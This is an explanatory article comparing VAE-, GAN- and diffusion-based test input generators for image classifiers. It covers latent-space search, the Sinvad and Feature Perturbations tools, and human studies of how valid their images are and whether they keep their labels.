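# VAE and GAN generators compared for neural network test input generation

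## How generative models produce test images and how the results are scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. In software testing, a test input generator is a program that produces artificial pictures meant to make an image classifier fail. The network being tested is called the classifier under test. Many recent generators use a generative model, a second neural network trained on example images to produce new ones like them. This model may be a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a diffusion model, and published comparisons differ on which works best.

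Most of the evidence comes from two of those comparisons. Riccio and Tonella (2022; conference version 2023), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, ran five test input generators and had 220 people examine the images. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model with the same search program and had 364 people judge the images.

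The studies use four public image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and centred on a black background. SVHN contains 600,000 colour images of digits, each 32 by 32 pixels, taken from photographs of house numbers; some include part of a neighbouring digit. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, also 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The 1,000-class version of ImageNet that testers use contains about 1.4 million much larger photographs of real objects such as pizzas and teddy bears.

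### Why test sets and pixel changes fall short

Developers normally hold back part of their labelled pictures from training and report the share that the finished classifier labels correctly. This number is useful, but Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* that it measures accuracy only on data from exactly the same source as the training data. A high score on the MNIST test digits is much weaker evidence about digits from people who write with a thicker pen than about further MNIST digits. Collecting a test set broad enough to represent real use, with a correct label on every picture, is often too expensive.

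Generating new images avoids the need to collect them but raises the oracle problem, which is that no program can supply the correct label for each new image. Dunn and colleagues define a failing test as an input $x$ for which $f(x) \neq O(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the classifier's label and $O(x)$ is the correct one. If a program could compute $O$, there would be no reason to train $f$.

The older way to get a labelled test image is to start from a picture with a known label and change it so little that the label cannot plausibly have changed. The tester usually sets a small limit $\epsilon$ on the distance between the two pictures, measured as either the largest change to any single pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) or the square root of the summed squared changes (the $\ell_2$ norm). A changed picture within that limit keeps the original label.

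Such a test can expose only one sort of fault, in which a classifier changes its label after a change too small to matter. A 9 with a different slant differs strongly from the original at dozens of pixels, so it lies far outside the limit, although any reader would still recognize it as a 9. Riccio and Tonella observe that tools that change pixels may search only the regions around their starting images and leave many other valid regions untested. They also consider the results more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because the altered images resemble an attacker's work more than anything a camera would record in ordinary use.

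Dropping the limit makes the problem worse. With 784 pixels and 256 grey levels, there are $256^{784}$ possible MNIST-sized pictures, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Nearly all of them look like static, and nobody can specify exactly which ones are meaningful. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) tried an unrestricted search on digits. They ran two searches towards the same target value of a "surprise" score, which measures how unusual the classifier's internal activity is compared with its activity on training data. One search altered pixels, while the other altered the latent vector of a VAE, the list of numbers from which the VAE draws its image. Both started from random values and came about equally close to the target, but the pixel search produced a picture without any overall structure, while the VAE search produced something that looked like a digit. This result is what the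 arithmetic would suggest, but it is weak evidence because it is one printed pair judged by eye.

A generative model maps latent vectors, which are lists of numbers, to images. Most of these vectors produce images that resemble the training data, and a tester can search freely through the space of all such vectors. VAEs, GANs and diffusion models differ in how they learn this mapping and in what the latent vector is.

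### Variational autoencoders

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE as two networks that train together. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$ for each position $j$ in the latent vector. Training then draws a vector at random from that range,

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The decoder turns $z$ back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a sum of two terms:

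$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right).$$

The reconstruction error measures how far the decoder's image is from the original. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the encoder's probability distribution for this image differs from a standard normal distribution. It is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, and it grows as the means move away from 0 or the spreads shrink below 1.

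The second term, the Kullback-Leibler term, makes a VAE useful for search. With the reconstruction error alone, training could give each picture its own isolated spot in the latent space, and the decoder would not have learned to produce sensible pictures from the vectors in between. The Kullback-Leibler term pushes the ranges together around the origin until they overlap, so a small change to the vector of a 9 tends to give a slightly different 9. This does not always work, and Riccio and Tonella attribute the unrecognisable pictures that generative tools produced to a lack of continuity in the latent space. VAE pictures also tend to look less realistic than those of a GAN.

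Because a VAE has an encoder, the tester can start with a real test image whose label is known. The encoder converts the image into a latent vector, which the search then alters. In the VAE that Maryam and colleagues used for MNIST, this vector has 400 numbers, compared with 784 pixels in the image.

### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN also consists of two networks, but they train against each other. In the version that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed, a generator $G$ turns a vector $z$ of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on the same quantity,

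$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where $x$ runs over real images. Each update of $D$ raises the quantity, by moving $D$'s output up on real images and down on generated ones. Each update of $G$ lowers it, by making generated images on which $D$'s output is high. In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, the process ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ outputs one half everywhere.

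In practice, GAN training is less straightforward because the two networks have to improve in step. Goodfellow and colleagues already warned that a generator trained too long against an unchanged discriminator may map many different vectors to the same image. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this problem, usually called mode collapse, as a generator exploiting weaknesses of the discriminator and producing only a few types of sample. For testing, mode collapse matters more than slight blur. If a GAN generates only 9s with a closed loop, searching its latent space will not reveal that the classifier fails on 9s with an open loop, and the failure count will not show that these were never tested.

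A plain GAN has no encoder, so a tester can't directly convert a real image into its vector. The tester instead draws a random vector, which produces an image without a label. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, Mirza and Osindero (2014) introduced the solution that testing tools later adopted, which is to feed the class label to both the generator and the discriminator during training. Their MNIST generator takes 100 random numbers and a label and outputs 784 pixel values. A tester can request a 9, use 9 as the expected answer, and keep the label fixed while the search changes the 100 numbers.

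That expected answer assumes that the generator produces the requested digit, but some vectors may yield a poor 9 or no 9 at all. The risk is clearer without a label input, because moving through the latent space can change the class. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line through the latent space of an ordinary GAN, a 1 turned into a 5 and a 7 into a 1. The VAEs in the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues also have no label input, and rely on staying near the encoded image to preserve its class.

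### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes a new image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* that training adds noise to a real image over a sequence of steps until little else remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. Maryam and colleagues say diffusion models train more steadily than GANs and are more resistant to mode collapse.

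The diffusion model tested is Stable Diffusion, which generates an image from a written description called the prompt. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. A second component combines these numbers with random noise and refines the resulting noisy latent vector step by step, guided by the prompt. A decoder then turns the final vector into an image. A search alters the initial noisy vector. The prompt names the subject and the class, and serves the same purpose as the label input in a conditional GAN.

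A setting called the guidance scale controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Higher values keep the image closer to the text but reduce variety and occasionally quality. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 when generating starting images and 1.4 when altering them. They explain that this favours faithful labels during the alterations and variety among the starting images. By their own description of the setting, these values should do the reverse, because the prompt had less influence during the alterations, when the label was at risk.

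A common argument for searching a latent space is that it is much smaller than pixel space. This is true for the GANs in the benchmark, whose latent vectors have 100 or 128 numbers. Stable Diffusion's vector has 16,384 numbers whatever the dataset, which is about a ninth of the number of pixel values in an ImageNet picture but some twenty times the number in an MNIST digit. For small pictures, therefore, the diffusion model's latent space is no smaller than pixel space, and its only advantage over pixel search is the denoising, which turns the altered vector into a plausible image.

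### Searching the latent space

Each of these models turns a vector into an image, so the same search procedure works for all of them. The search starts from a seed, a vector whose image has a known label that the classifier predicts correctly. The initial prediction must be correct because the search aims to find a change that causes a misclassification.

The search makes several altered copies of the seed. Each copy, or mutation, follows the formula

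$$z' = z + \epsilon \cdot \delta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each position in $z$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation step, which sets the size of the change. The generative model draws a picture from every $z'$, and the classifier processes each picture. Its last layer, the softmax, outputs one score per class. The scores add up to 1, and testers read them as degrees of confidence. Maryam and colleagues boil them down to a single number:

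$$\text{fitness} = (\text{score of the expected class}) - (\text{highest score of any other class}).$$

The value is positive when the classifier gives the expected label and negative when it gives a different one. The search keeps the candidates with the lowest values, mutates them, and repeats until a value drops below zero or the budget runs out.

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a model's latent vector has only two numbers and the seed (0.40, −1.10) gives a clear 9. With $\delta = 0.5$ and a random draw of (−0.70, 1.30), the mutation adds (−0.35, 0.65), and the new vector is (0.05, −0.45). Its picture is still a 9, with the top of the loop a little flatter. Say it was the best candidate of its round. The search might then continue like this:

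| Round | Best vector | Score for "9" | Score for "4" | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (0.40, −1.10) | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 1 | (0.05, −0.45) | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 2 | (−0.20, 0.10) | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | (−0.45, 0.30) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

In the third round the label flips from 9 to 4, and the program stops and reports a failure. Among real tools, the benchmark's genetic algorithm also splices pairs of surviving vectors, and several tools clamp values, which keeps them within the range observed during the generator's training. With a very small perturbation step, the budget may run out before any label flips, while a large step can skip the interesting 9s and produce a picture of something else.

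The program never checks whether the picture still shows a 9. The fitness in the table could have fallen because the classifier is bad at 9s with flat loops, or because the loop opened at the top and the drawing became a 4, in which case the score for "4" was right to rise. The search rewards both outcomes equally. A better classifier would probably push the search towards the second, because it makes fewer real mistakes for the search to find. This fits an earlier study by Riccio and Tonella, in which failure-inducing pictures were more likely to be unrecognisable when the classifier under test was good than when it was poor.

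### What counts as a failure

Maryam and colleagues open their paper with three misclassified digits that show the difficulty. The following version of their example adds some details. All three images started as 9s. The first is still clearly a 9, but the classifier labels it 4. The second changed during the search until people read it as a 4, and the classifier also labels it 4. The third is a shapeless blot, which the classifier labels 7.

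A raw count records three failures, but only the first gives the developers information about a defect. The classifier is right about the second picture, and the expected label is out of date. If the developers added that picture to the training data under its seed's label, they would train the classifier to call a 4 a 9. The blot has no right answer. An ordinary program can reject bad input, as a square-root function may raise an error for a negative number, but a classifier returns a label for any picture of the right dimensions. For example, a network trained on animals will label a photograph of a car as an animal.

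Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from that domain. An unrecognizable blot is therefore invalid. They distinguish validity from realism. For example, a heavily edited photograph of a dog may look absurd but still show a dog. Automated validators can estimate validity from how closely an image resembles the training data, but they do not check whether its label is still correct.

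The second picture does not preserve its label. A valid picture preserves its label if people see the same class in it as in the seed. Riccio and Tonella call it a true misclassification when the network misclassifies a valid picture that has preserved its label.

Failure yield is the number of failures a generator produces from a given number of seeds or within a given budget. It matters because a generator that produces no failures also produces no true misclassifications. But the generator with the higher failure yield can produce fewer true misclassifications. As a hypothetical example, suppose generator A produces 90 failures, of which half are valid, and 40 per cent of the valid ones keep their label. That leaves 18 true misclassifications. Generator B produces 40 failures, of which 90 per cent are valid, and three quarters of the valid ones keep their label, which leaves 27.

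Maryam and colleagues calculate each percentage from a different base: the misclassification rate from the seeds that the classifier labelled correctly, the validity rate from the misclassified pictures, and the label preservation rate from the valid pictures among those. A generator can therefore score 100 per cent on label preservation with only two valid pictures, if both keep their labels. It can also have a perfect misclassification rate even if the classifier mislabelled most of its seeds, because the rate excludes those seeds. The absolute numbers are a safer guide to how many usable pictures a tester gets.

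Diversity is harder to measure. A hundred true misclassifications of the same flat-looped 9 reveal only one weakness, so some studies measure how far apart the failing images are in pixel space, or how much of a range of features (such as stroke thickness) they cover. Others measure neuron coverage, which is how many of the classifier's neurons the tests activate. This measure has a poor record. Riccio and Tonella cite experiments in which higher coverage did not reliably come with more failures and could come with less natural images. Maryam and colleagues did not score diversity and list it as future work, so their results would not have penalized a GAN for partial mode collapse.

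## Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, a VAE method and a GAN method tested by their own authors

Riccio and Tonella compared five tools, two of which search with a generative model. Sinvad uses a VAE, and Feature Perturbations uses a GAN. Each tool's developers had already tested it and reported good results, but the two groups had different ideas of what a good test image is.

### How Sinvad searches

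Kang and colleagues use the VAE to encode a real test image $i_0$ as a latent vector $E(i_0)$, then search from that vector with one of two methods.

The simpler method is hill climbing. It adds a random number from a standard normal distribution to one element of the latent vector, keeps the change if the score improves, and moves on to the next element. Kang and colleagues used it to reach a chosen level of surprise, with the fitness

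$$f(i) = |\text{LSA}(i) - t|,$$

where $t$ is the target level. LSA, or likelihood-based surprise adequacy, is the surprise score from their comparison with pixel search, calculated from the classifier's second-to-last layer. Riccio and Tonella describe the goal as surprise coverage, which rises as a set of tests spans more levels of surprise. A tester could achieve this by running the search with many different targets. High surprise does not by itself mean failure, because a classifier can label an unusual digit correctly.

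To find failures, Sinvad uses a genetic algorithm with a different fitness, which it tries to make as small as possible:

$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the classifier's label has not changed} \\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The search gives no credit to a candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence without changing its label. Among candidates that change the label, it ranks the one closest to the seed highest. The first generation adds standard normal noise to every element of the seed's vector. For a vector of 400 numbers, this noise has a length of about 20, roughly the distance between a randomly drawn vector and the origin. The search therefore starts with candidates far from the seed and works back towards it. In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) sped up the search by mutating only the elements that matter most and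 resetting some of the others to the seed's values.

The winning image lies just past the point where the label changes. One of the examples in the paper could be read as a 4 or a 9. Kang and colleagues wanted such borderline images, and this affects how to interpret their human study.

### The human study of Sinvad

Kang and colleagues reasoned that a search through raw pixels can fool a classifier with noise that people ignore. In a space that contains only realistic digits, a good classifier should be uncertain only about digits that really lie between two classes. They therefore used human confusion as an indirect measure of realism.

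They took 100 seeds from MNIST and 100 from EMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten letters. From each seed, Sinvad produced an image on the classifier's boundary between two classes. Two standard pixel attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), produced images on the same boundary. About 300 paid raters per dataset each saw 33 images and scored from 1 to 5 how much each image resembled either class. The confusion score was

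$$5 - |\text{score for one class} - \text{score for the other}|.$$

An image that is clearly a 7, with 5 for "7" and 1 for "9", gets the lowest score, 1. An image with 3 for both gets the highest score, 5.

Sinvad's image was the most confusing in 55 per cent of the MNIST comparisons and 58 per cent of the EMNIST ones. Each comparison used four images made from or including the same seed. Sinvad's advantage over FGSM, the next most confusing method, was statistically significant but small to medium. Kang and colleagues also added the two class scores together to check that Sinvad was not simply producing meaningless shapes, and they timed the answers.

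| Average | Real images | C&W | FGSM | Sinvad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores, MNIST | 6.24 | 6.24 | 6.15 | 6.12 |
| Sum of scores, EMNIST | 6.44 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.55 |
| Seconds per answer, MNIST | 6.13 | 6.69 | 6.90 | 7.20 |
| Seconds per answer, EMNIST | 6.64 | 6.93 | 7.19 | 7.35 |

The sums for Sinvad and for real images do not differ significantly, so it is unlikely that many of Sinvad's images were static. But the check is fairly weak, because a clear 7 scores 5 + 1 = 6 and a smudge that looks vaguely like both digits can score 3 + 3 = 6. Nobody asked the raters whether the image was a digit. The extra time spent on Sinvad's images adds little evidence, because the difference from FGSM was tiny on MNIST and not significant on EMNIST.

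The study supports using Sinvad to generate borderline characters, but not true misclassifications, which require people to see the seed's class in the image. An image that raters find equally like a 7 and a 9 has no clear label for the classifier to get wrong. Kang and colleagues count this ambiguity as a success, but it would probably hurt Sinvad in a test of label preservation.

### Boundary tests and mislabelled training data

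Kang and colleagues next checked whether the classifier was as uncertain as the people by measuring the gap between its two highest class scores, which is close to 0 at a boundary. On MNIST, the average gap was 0.06 for 10,000 Sinvad images and 0.996 for ordinary test images. On FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the averages were 0.13 and 0.92. On ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, they were 0.04 and 0.20, but the Sinvad average came from only 200 images, and the ordinary images were already close to a boundary.

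These gaps confirm that the search optimises its fitness function. They can't show that a VAE does this better than another method, because the comparison was with unmodified test images. The 2020 paper had made the same comparison by switching off random neurons and measuring how much the predictions varied. The variation was 0.75 for Sinvad's MNIST images and 0.14 for the test set. Kang and colleagues reported a similar contrast for a second dataset, which they label CIFAR-10 in their table, although they describe only MNIST and SVHN in their set-up.

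A more practical experiment tested whether Sinvad could help detect mislabelled training data. The researchers mixed the labels of two classes that the classifier seldom confuses, such as 0 and 1, and trained a new classifier for each level of mixing. They then counted how often Sinvad could turn an image of one class into an image that the classifier assigned to the other. When at most 10 per cent of the labels were mixed, this success rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of labels mixed on MNIST, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary test error. On the small ImageNet images the correlations were 0.83 and 0.45. With 20 per cent or more mixed, the two measures did about equally well.

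This use of Sinvad does not require every image to keep its label, because it relies on the success rate over many attempts. But it does need a baseline. Kang and colleagues subtracted the success rate of a classifier trained on clean labels, and a tester who suspects bad labels may not have such a classifier.

In 2020 they also searched for images on which two SVHN classifiers disagreed. This avoids part of the oracle problem, because if an image is valid and has a single correct label, at least one classifier must be wrong. They printed a few examples but did not count how many of the images were valid.

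### Choosing the VAE

Sinvad can only search images that its decoder can produce. Kang and colleagues tested VAEs by encoding and decoding real images, then checking whether a classifier still recognised them. They varied the length of the latent vector and compared fully connected layers, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, with convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels.

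On MNIST and FashionMNIST, vectors with fewer than ten numbers were too short. The VAEs still reproduced typical digits, but different VAEs turned an unusual 7 into a 3, a 4 or a 9. With ten or more numbers, recognition accuracy varied by no more than ten per cent, and it began to fall when the vector had more numbers than the image's 784 pixels. Fully connected layers did slightly better than convolutional ones. Kang and colleagues suggest that, once accuracy has levelled off, a shorter vector may be preferable because the search has fewer directions to explore. If so, the 400 numbers they used for MNIST may be more than necessary.

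Larger photographs need a better VAE. On the 32-pixel ImageNet images, a ten-class classifier was right on 67.4 per cent of the originals. Its accuracy fell to 59.5 per cent on images rebuilt by a pretrained "very deep" VAE, and to 32.6 per cent on those rebuilt by a simple fully connected VAE. With the simple VAE, about half of the correct classifications are lost before the search changes anything. Kang and colleagues could not retrain the deep model to vary its design because it required up to 99 gigabytes of memory.

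The advice relies on reconstruction, which shows whether an encoded image keeps its class when its vector is unchanged. A VAE could pass that test and still produce meaningless images from nearby vectors, which are the ones the search uses. The VAE also reproduces gaps in its training data. If one ethnic group is rare in a set of training faces, for example, Sinvad will seldom produce faces from that group.

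### How Feature Perturbations changes an image

Feature Perturbations generates each seed with a conditional GAN instead of encoding a real image. Dunn and colleagues used a BigGAN trained on ImageNet that produces 512 by 512 pixel images.

A generator works in layers, each of which passes a block of numbers, called activations, to the next. Early layers tend to control large features such as the shape and position of an object, while late layers control edges and texture. The tool draws the seed again and adds a small change $p_i$ to the output of layer $i$:

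$$a_i = g_i(a_{i-1}) + p_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is the layer's normal computation and $a_{i-1}$ is the previous layer's altered output. Every later layer works from the altered numbers, so a change in an early layer can cloud over a whole sky or move a dog across a lawn, and the rest of the picture adjusts to it. In their 2021 experiments, Dunn and colleagues changed only the first six of BigGAN's 18 layers.

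They chose the changes by gradient descent. The tester picks a wrong label $t$ and a confidence margin $c$, and the search reduces

$$L(p) = \max_{y \neq t} f_y(x) - f_t(x) + c,$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $y$ on the current image $x$. When $L$ falls below zero, the score for $t$ leads every other score by more than $c$. The derivatives of $L$ show how to adjust all the activations at once, whereas Sinvad has to try random changes and see which help. On average, one test took 0.8 minutes.

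Riccio and Tonella list Feature Perturbations as a black-box tool, meaning one that needs only the classifier's outputs. But the search in the original papers computes derivatives through the classifier, so it needs the classifier's weights.

### Scaling, size limits and clamping

Adding numbers to neuron activations inside a generator can push it into states it never reached in training, and the image may then become incoherent. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, took two precautions against this, one of which was to multiply each change by the standard deviation of the neuron it affected. Without this scaling, a change of 0.5 would be moderate for a neuron that ranges from −1 to 1 but very large for one that ranges from −0.1 to 0.1.

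They also limited the combined size of all the changes, measured with the $\ell_2$ norm. The limit began at 1, and after every step the program multiplied it by 1.03 and added 0.1, so it reached about 16 after 50 steps and 80 after 100. Starting with a small limit and loosening it slowly helps the search find a failure near the seed, where the picture is more likely to have kept its class.

Clamping is a different safeguard. It records the lowest and highest values that an activation takes in normal use and cuts off anything outside them:

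$$a' = \min(\max(a + p,\ a_{\text{low}}),\ a_{\text{high}}).$$

If a neuron's value has ranged from −1 to 1 and is now 0.9, adding 0.5 gives 1.4, which clamping reduces to 1. Scaling alone would leave it at 1.4. Neither of the two papers on Feature Perturbations describes clamping. The closest step is in the 2020 experiments on MNIST, where some layers turn every negative number into zero. Dunn and colleagues made their changes before that operation, so the next layer never received negative numbers, which were absent in training. This imposes a lower limit of zero but no upper limit. Even full clamping would limit each value separately, and values that are normal individually can still form a combination that the generator has never produced.

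### What people and classifiers made of the GAN images

In the 2020 study, five human judges first voted on whether an unaltered BigGAN image showed the requested class. If a majority said yes, those judges then saw the original next to the altered image and voted on whether the altered image still showed that class.

For each combination of classifier and altered layers, the judges saw an average of about 192 unaltered images and rejected about 53, more than a quarter. The classifier under test had already given all of these images the requested label. In their 2021 paper, Dunn and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as evidence that the generator consistently draws the right class. They also report that around 80 per cent of the altered tests kept their label. Because the earlier study discarded rejected seeds first, the share of usable tests without human screening is probably lower,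 about 58 per cent if both rates carried over. The voting procedure may also have favoured the tool, since a judge who has just accepted a picture of a palace and sees it beside the altered version is likely to be generous about the second picture.

In their 2021 paper, Dunn and colleagues examined whether the tests could expose known faults by training eight classifiers on deliberately biased photographs. One learned to tell palaces from castles by whether the sky was clear or cloudy. They generated 200 tests for each classifier, half in each direction, and counted how many visibly changed the feature behind the fault. The shares were 67 and 73 per cent for palaces and castles, 94 and 88 per cent for a fault based on colour saturation, but only 15 and 16 per cent for one based on which side of a mug had its handle.

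The researchers judged these changes themselves and knew which fault to look for. They also did not report the same percentages for classifiers without the faults, and some skies might have turned cloudy anyway as the image changed from a palace to a castle. The results do show a limit of the GAN. Tests that began with an orange exposed a fault involving leaves 69 per cent of the time, but tests that began with a lemon did so only 11 per cent of the time, most likely because BigGAN seldom generates lemons surrounded by leaves.

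Feature Perturbations produced at least 200 failures for every pair of classes against EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. Dunn and colleagues also ran the tests on two classifiers trained to resist pixel changes, to see whether pixel changes would have found the same faults. These classifiers were right on 58 and 55 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images and 56 and 53 per cent of pixel-based tests, but only 27 and 24 per cent of the Feature Perturbations tests.

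Tests that no longer show the expected class could account for part of this difference. If they made up a fifth of the total, the 27 per cent score would rise to at most 34 per cent on the rest, still far below 56. The evidence is weaker for tests made against an older classifier, ResNet50. On those tests, the robust classifiers scored 36 and 32 per cent for the pixel-based method and 25 and 22 per cent for the GAN method, and the same correction would remove about half of the gap.

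The 2020 study supports the view that the two kinds of test find different faults. When Dunn and colleagues changed only the first six layers, the classifiers trained against pixel changes failed after average changes of 33 and 29 units, while EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet50 failed after 97 and 89. This training had apparently made the classifiers more dependent on large features. It did not make a classifier worse on MNIST, which has far fewer large features to change.

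### Why these results do not rank the tools

The two research programmes differ at almost every point that could affect a score.

| | Sinvad | Feature Perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | VAE | GAN |
| Seed | Encoded real image | New image with a requested label |
| What the search changes | The latent vector | Activations inside the generator |
| Search | Hill climbing or genetic algorithm | Gradient descent |
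| Wrong label sought | Usually any | One chosen in advance |
| Main image sizes | 28 or 32 pixels square | 512 pixels square |
| Question put to people | How much does it resemble each of two classes? | Does it show the intended class? |

Both groups used ImageNet, but a colour image in the GAN experiments contains 256 times as many values as one in the VAE experiments. Both also used MNIST, but Kang and colleagues reported confusion scores while Dunn and colleagues reported how large a change each classifier could withstand, and no conversion exists between the two measures.

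The 80 per cent of GAN tests that kept their label and the 55 per cent of comparisons that Sinvad won are not comparable, because the first figure rises when people still recognise the seed's class and the second rises when they become unsure of it. Many of Dunn's judges would probably fail to recognise the seed's class in Sinvad's borderline digits, and Kang's raters would not find a clearly recognisable GAN image confusing.

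The two tools use different search methods as well as different generators, so even a shared measure would not isolate the generator's effect. Kang and colleagues say that a GAN could replace their VAE, and Dunn and colleagues say that a VAE could replace their GAN if its images were good enough, but neither group tried the swap. Riccio and Tonella later assessed both tools with the same human rating procedure, but each tool still used its own search method.

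## The 2023 study with 220 human raters

Riccio and Tonella compared Sinvad and Feature Perturbations in a study they presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in May 2023. Both tools had to generate images that the same classifiers would misclassify, and raters from the same pool answered the same questions about the images. Each tool kept its own search method, but on ImageNet both used the same image generator.

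### Five tools, two labels and no budget

The other three tools, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepJanus, serve as a reference. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of real images. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole picture, covers part of it with a patch of random pixels, or raises the values in random squares, while DLFuzz adds faint noise. DeepJanus, Riccio and Tonella's own earlier tool, converts a digit into a set of curves, moves the points that control the curves, and turns the result back into pixels. Riccio and Tonella found no workable set of curves for photographs, so they left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet runs.

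The classifiers under test were LeNet, a small network for MNIST; a network with seven convolutional layers for SVHN; and VGG16, a 16-layer network for ImageNet. Some of the tools run on TensorFlow and others on PyTorch, the two main neural network frameworks. Riccio and Tonella copied the trained weights from one framework to the other so that every tool tested the same classifier.

Neither generative tool covered all three datasets, so Riccio and Tonella adapted both. For SVHN, they retrained the GAN that Feature Perturbations had used on MNIST. For ImageNet, they replaced Sinvad's VAE with BigGAN, which Feature Perturbations already used.

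Each tool had to produce 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, for a total of 1,080 images across all tools. To save computing time, all the seeds in a task had the same label, which was 5 for MNIST and SVHN and pizza for ImageNet. This limits how far the percentages generalise. A 5 needs only one more stroke to become a 6, and a digit that resembles fewer others might have kept its label more often.

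Riccio and Tonella set no limit on time or attempts, because they wanted enough images from every tool to judge validity. The comparison therefore doesn't measure failure yield. A tool that needed 100 seeds to reach 100 failures would have the same entry in the results as one that needed 5,000. The missing limit may also have lowered image quality, since an unlimited search can move a long way from a seed that the classifier handles well.

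### The rating protocol

The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Riccio and Tonella divided the images among 110 surveys of about ten images each, with images from all the tools mixed together. Two people answered each survey, for a total of 220 raters.

For digit images, raters picked one of the ten digits or answered that the image was not a handwritten digit (for SVHN, not a house number). ImageNet has too many classes to list, so its raters chose among four answers: pizza, the class that VGG16 had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object. The shorter list makes it easier for an image to keep its label. A rater who sees something round and reddish will probably choose pizza from the four options, while a rater unsure about a 5 has nine other digits to consider.

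Every survey contained one attention check, a picture with an obvious answer. Riccio and Tonella accepted answers only from people who passed it, and they restricted the work to people with an approval rate above 95 per cent.

Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both raters assigned it a class, and as invalid if both said it belonged to none. They discarded the image if only one rater assigned it a class. This removed between 1 and 7 per cent of each tool's images on MNIST and between 24 and 32 per cent on SVHN, so the SVHN percentages describe only the images that people found easier to judge.

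The rule counts a picture as valid even if one rater calls it a 5 and the other a 3, because both named a digit, although their disagreement shows that it has no clear label. Riccio and Tonella do not say how such a picture counts towards label preservation. This matters most for Sinvad, whose developers wanted images that lie between two classes.

### What the raters accepted

For images on which the raters agreed, the table gives the share they called valid and the share of those valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza. The classifier had already labeled every image as something else, so a valid image that kept its original label is a true misclassification.

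| Tool | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

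Sinvad, the VAE tool, and Feature Perturbations, the GAN tool, performed similarly on MNIST. People recognised almost every image as a digit, but only 56 of Sinvad's 96 valid images and 50 of Feature Perturbations' 93 were still 5s. In the rest, the search had changed the digit, so the classifier's new prediction may have been correct.

The two pixel tools kept far more labels because faint noise can't change a digit's shape. DeepJanus is the more useful comparison because it reshapes the digit, as the generative tools do, and it still kept 93 per cent of the labels. A tool can therefore change the shape of a 5 enough to make LeNet misclassify it without turning it into something else. This means the two generative tools could have avoided losing so many labels, at least on simple digits.

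On SVHN, six of Sinvad's 67 valid images kept their label, compared with 28 of 61 for Feature Perturbations, the other generative tool. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of that size. Sinvad had the higher validity rate, at 90 per cent compared with 81, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance. Sinvad's valid images were convincing house numbers, but they almost always showed a different digit from the original. In one of the paper's examples, the raters saw a 1 in an image that began as a 5.

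The tools may not have caused all of the label loss on SVHN. DLFuzz adds slight noise, which should not turn one digit into another on either dataset, yet it kept 99 per cent of its labels on MNIST and only 50 per cent on SVHN. SVHN's photographs are small and sometimes include part of the next digit, so people may have disagreed with the dataset's label before any tool changed the image. Ratings of the unaltered seeds would have settled this, but Riccio and Tonella report none.

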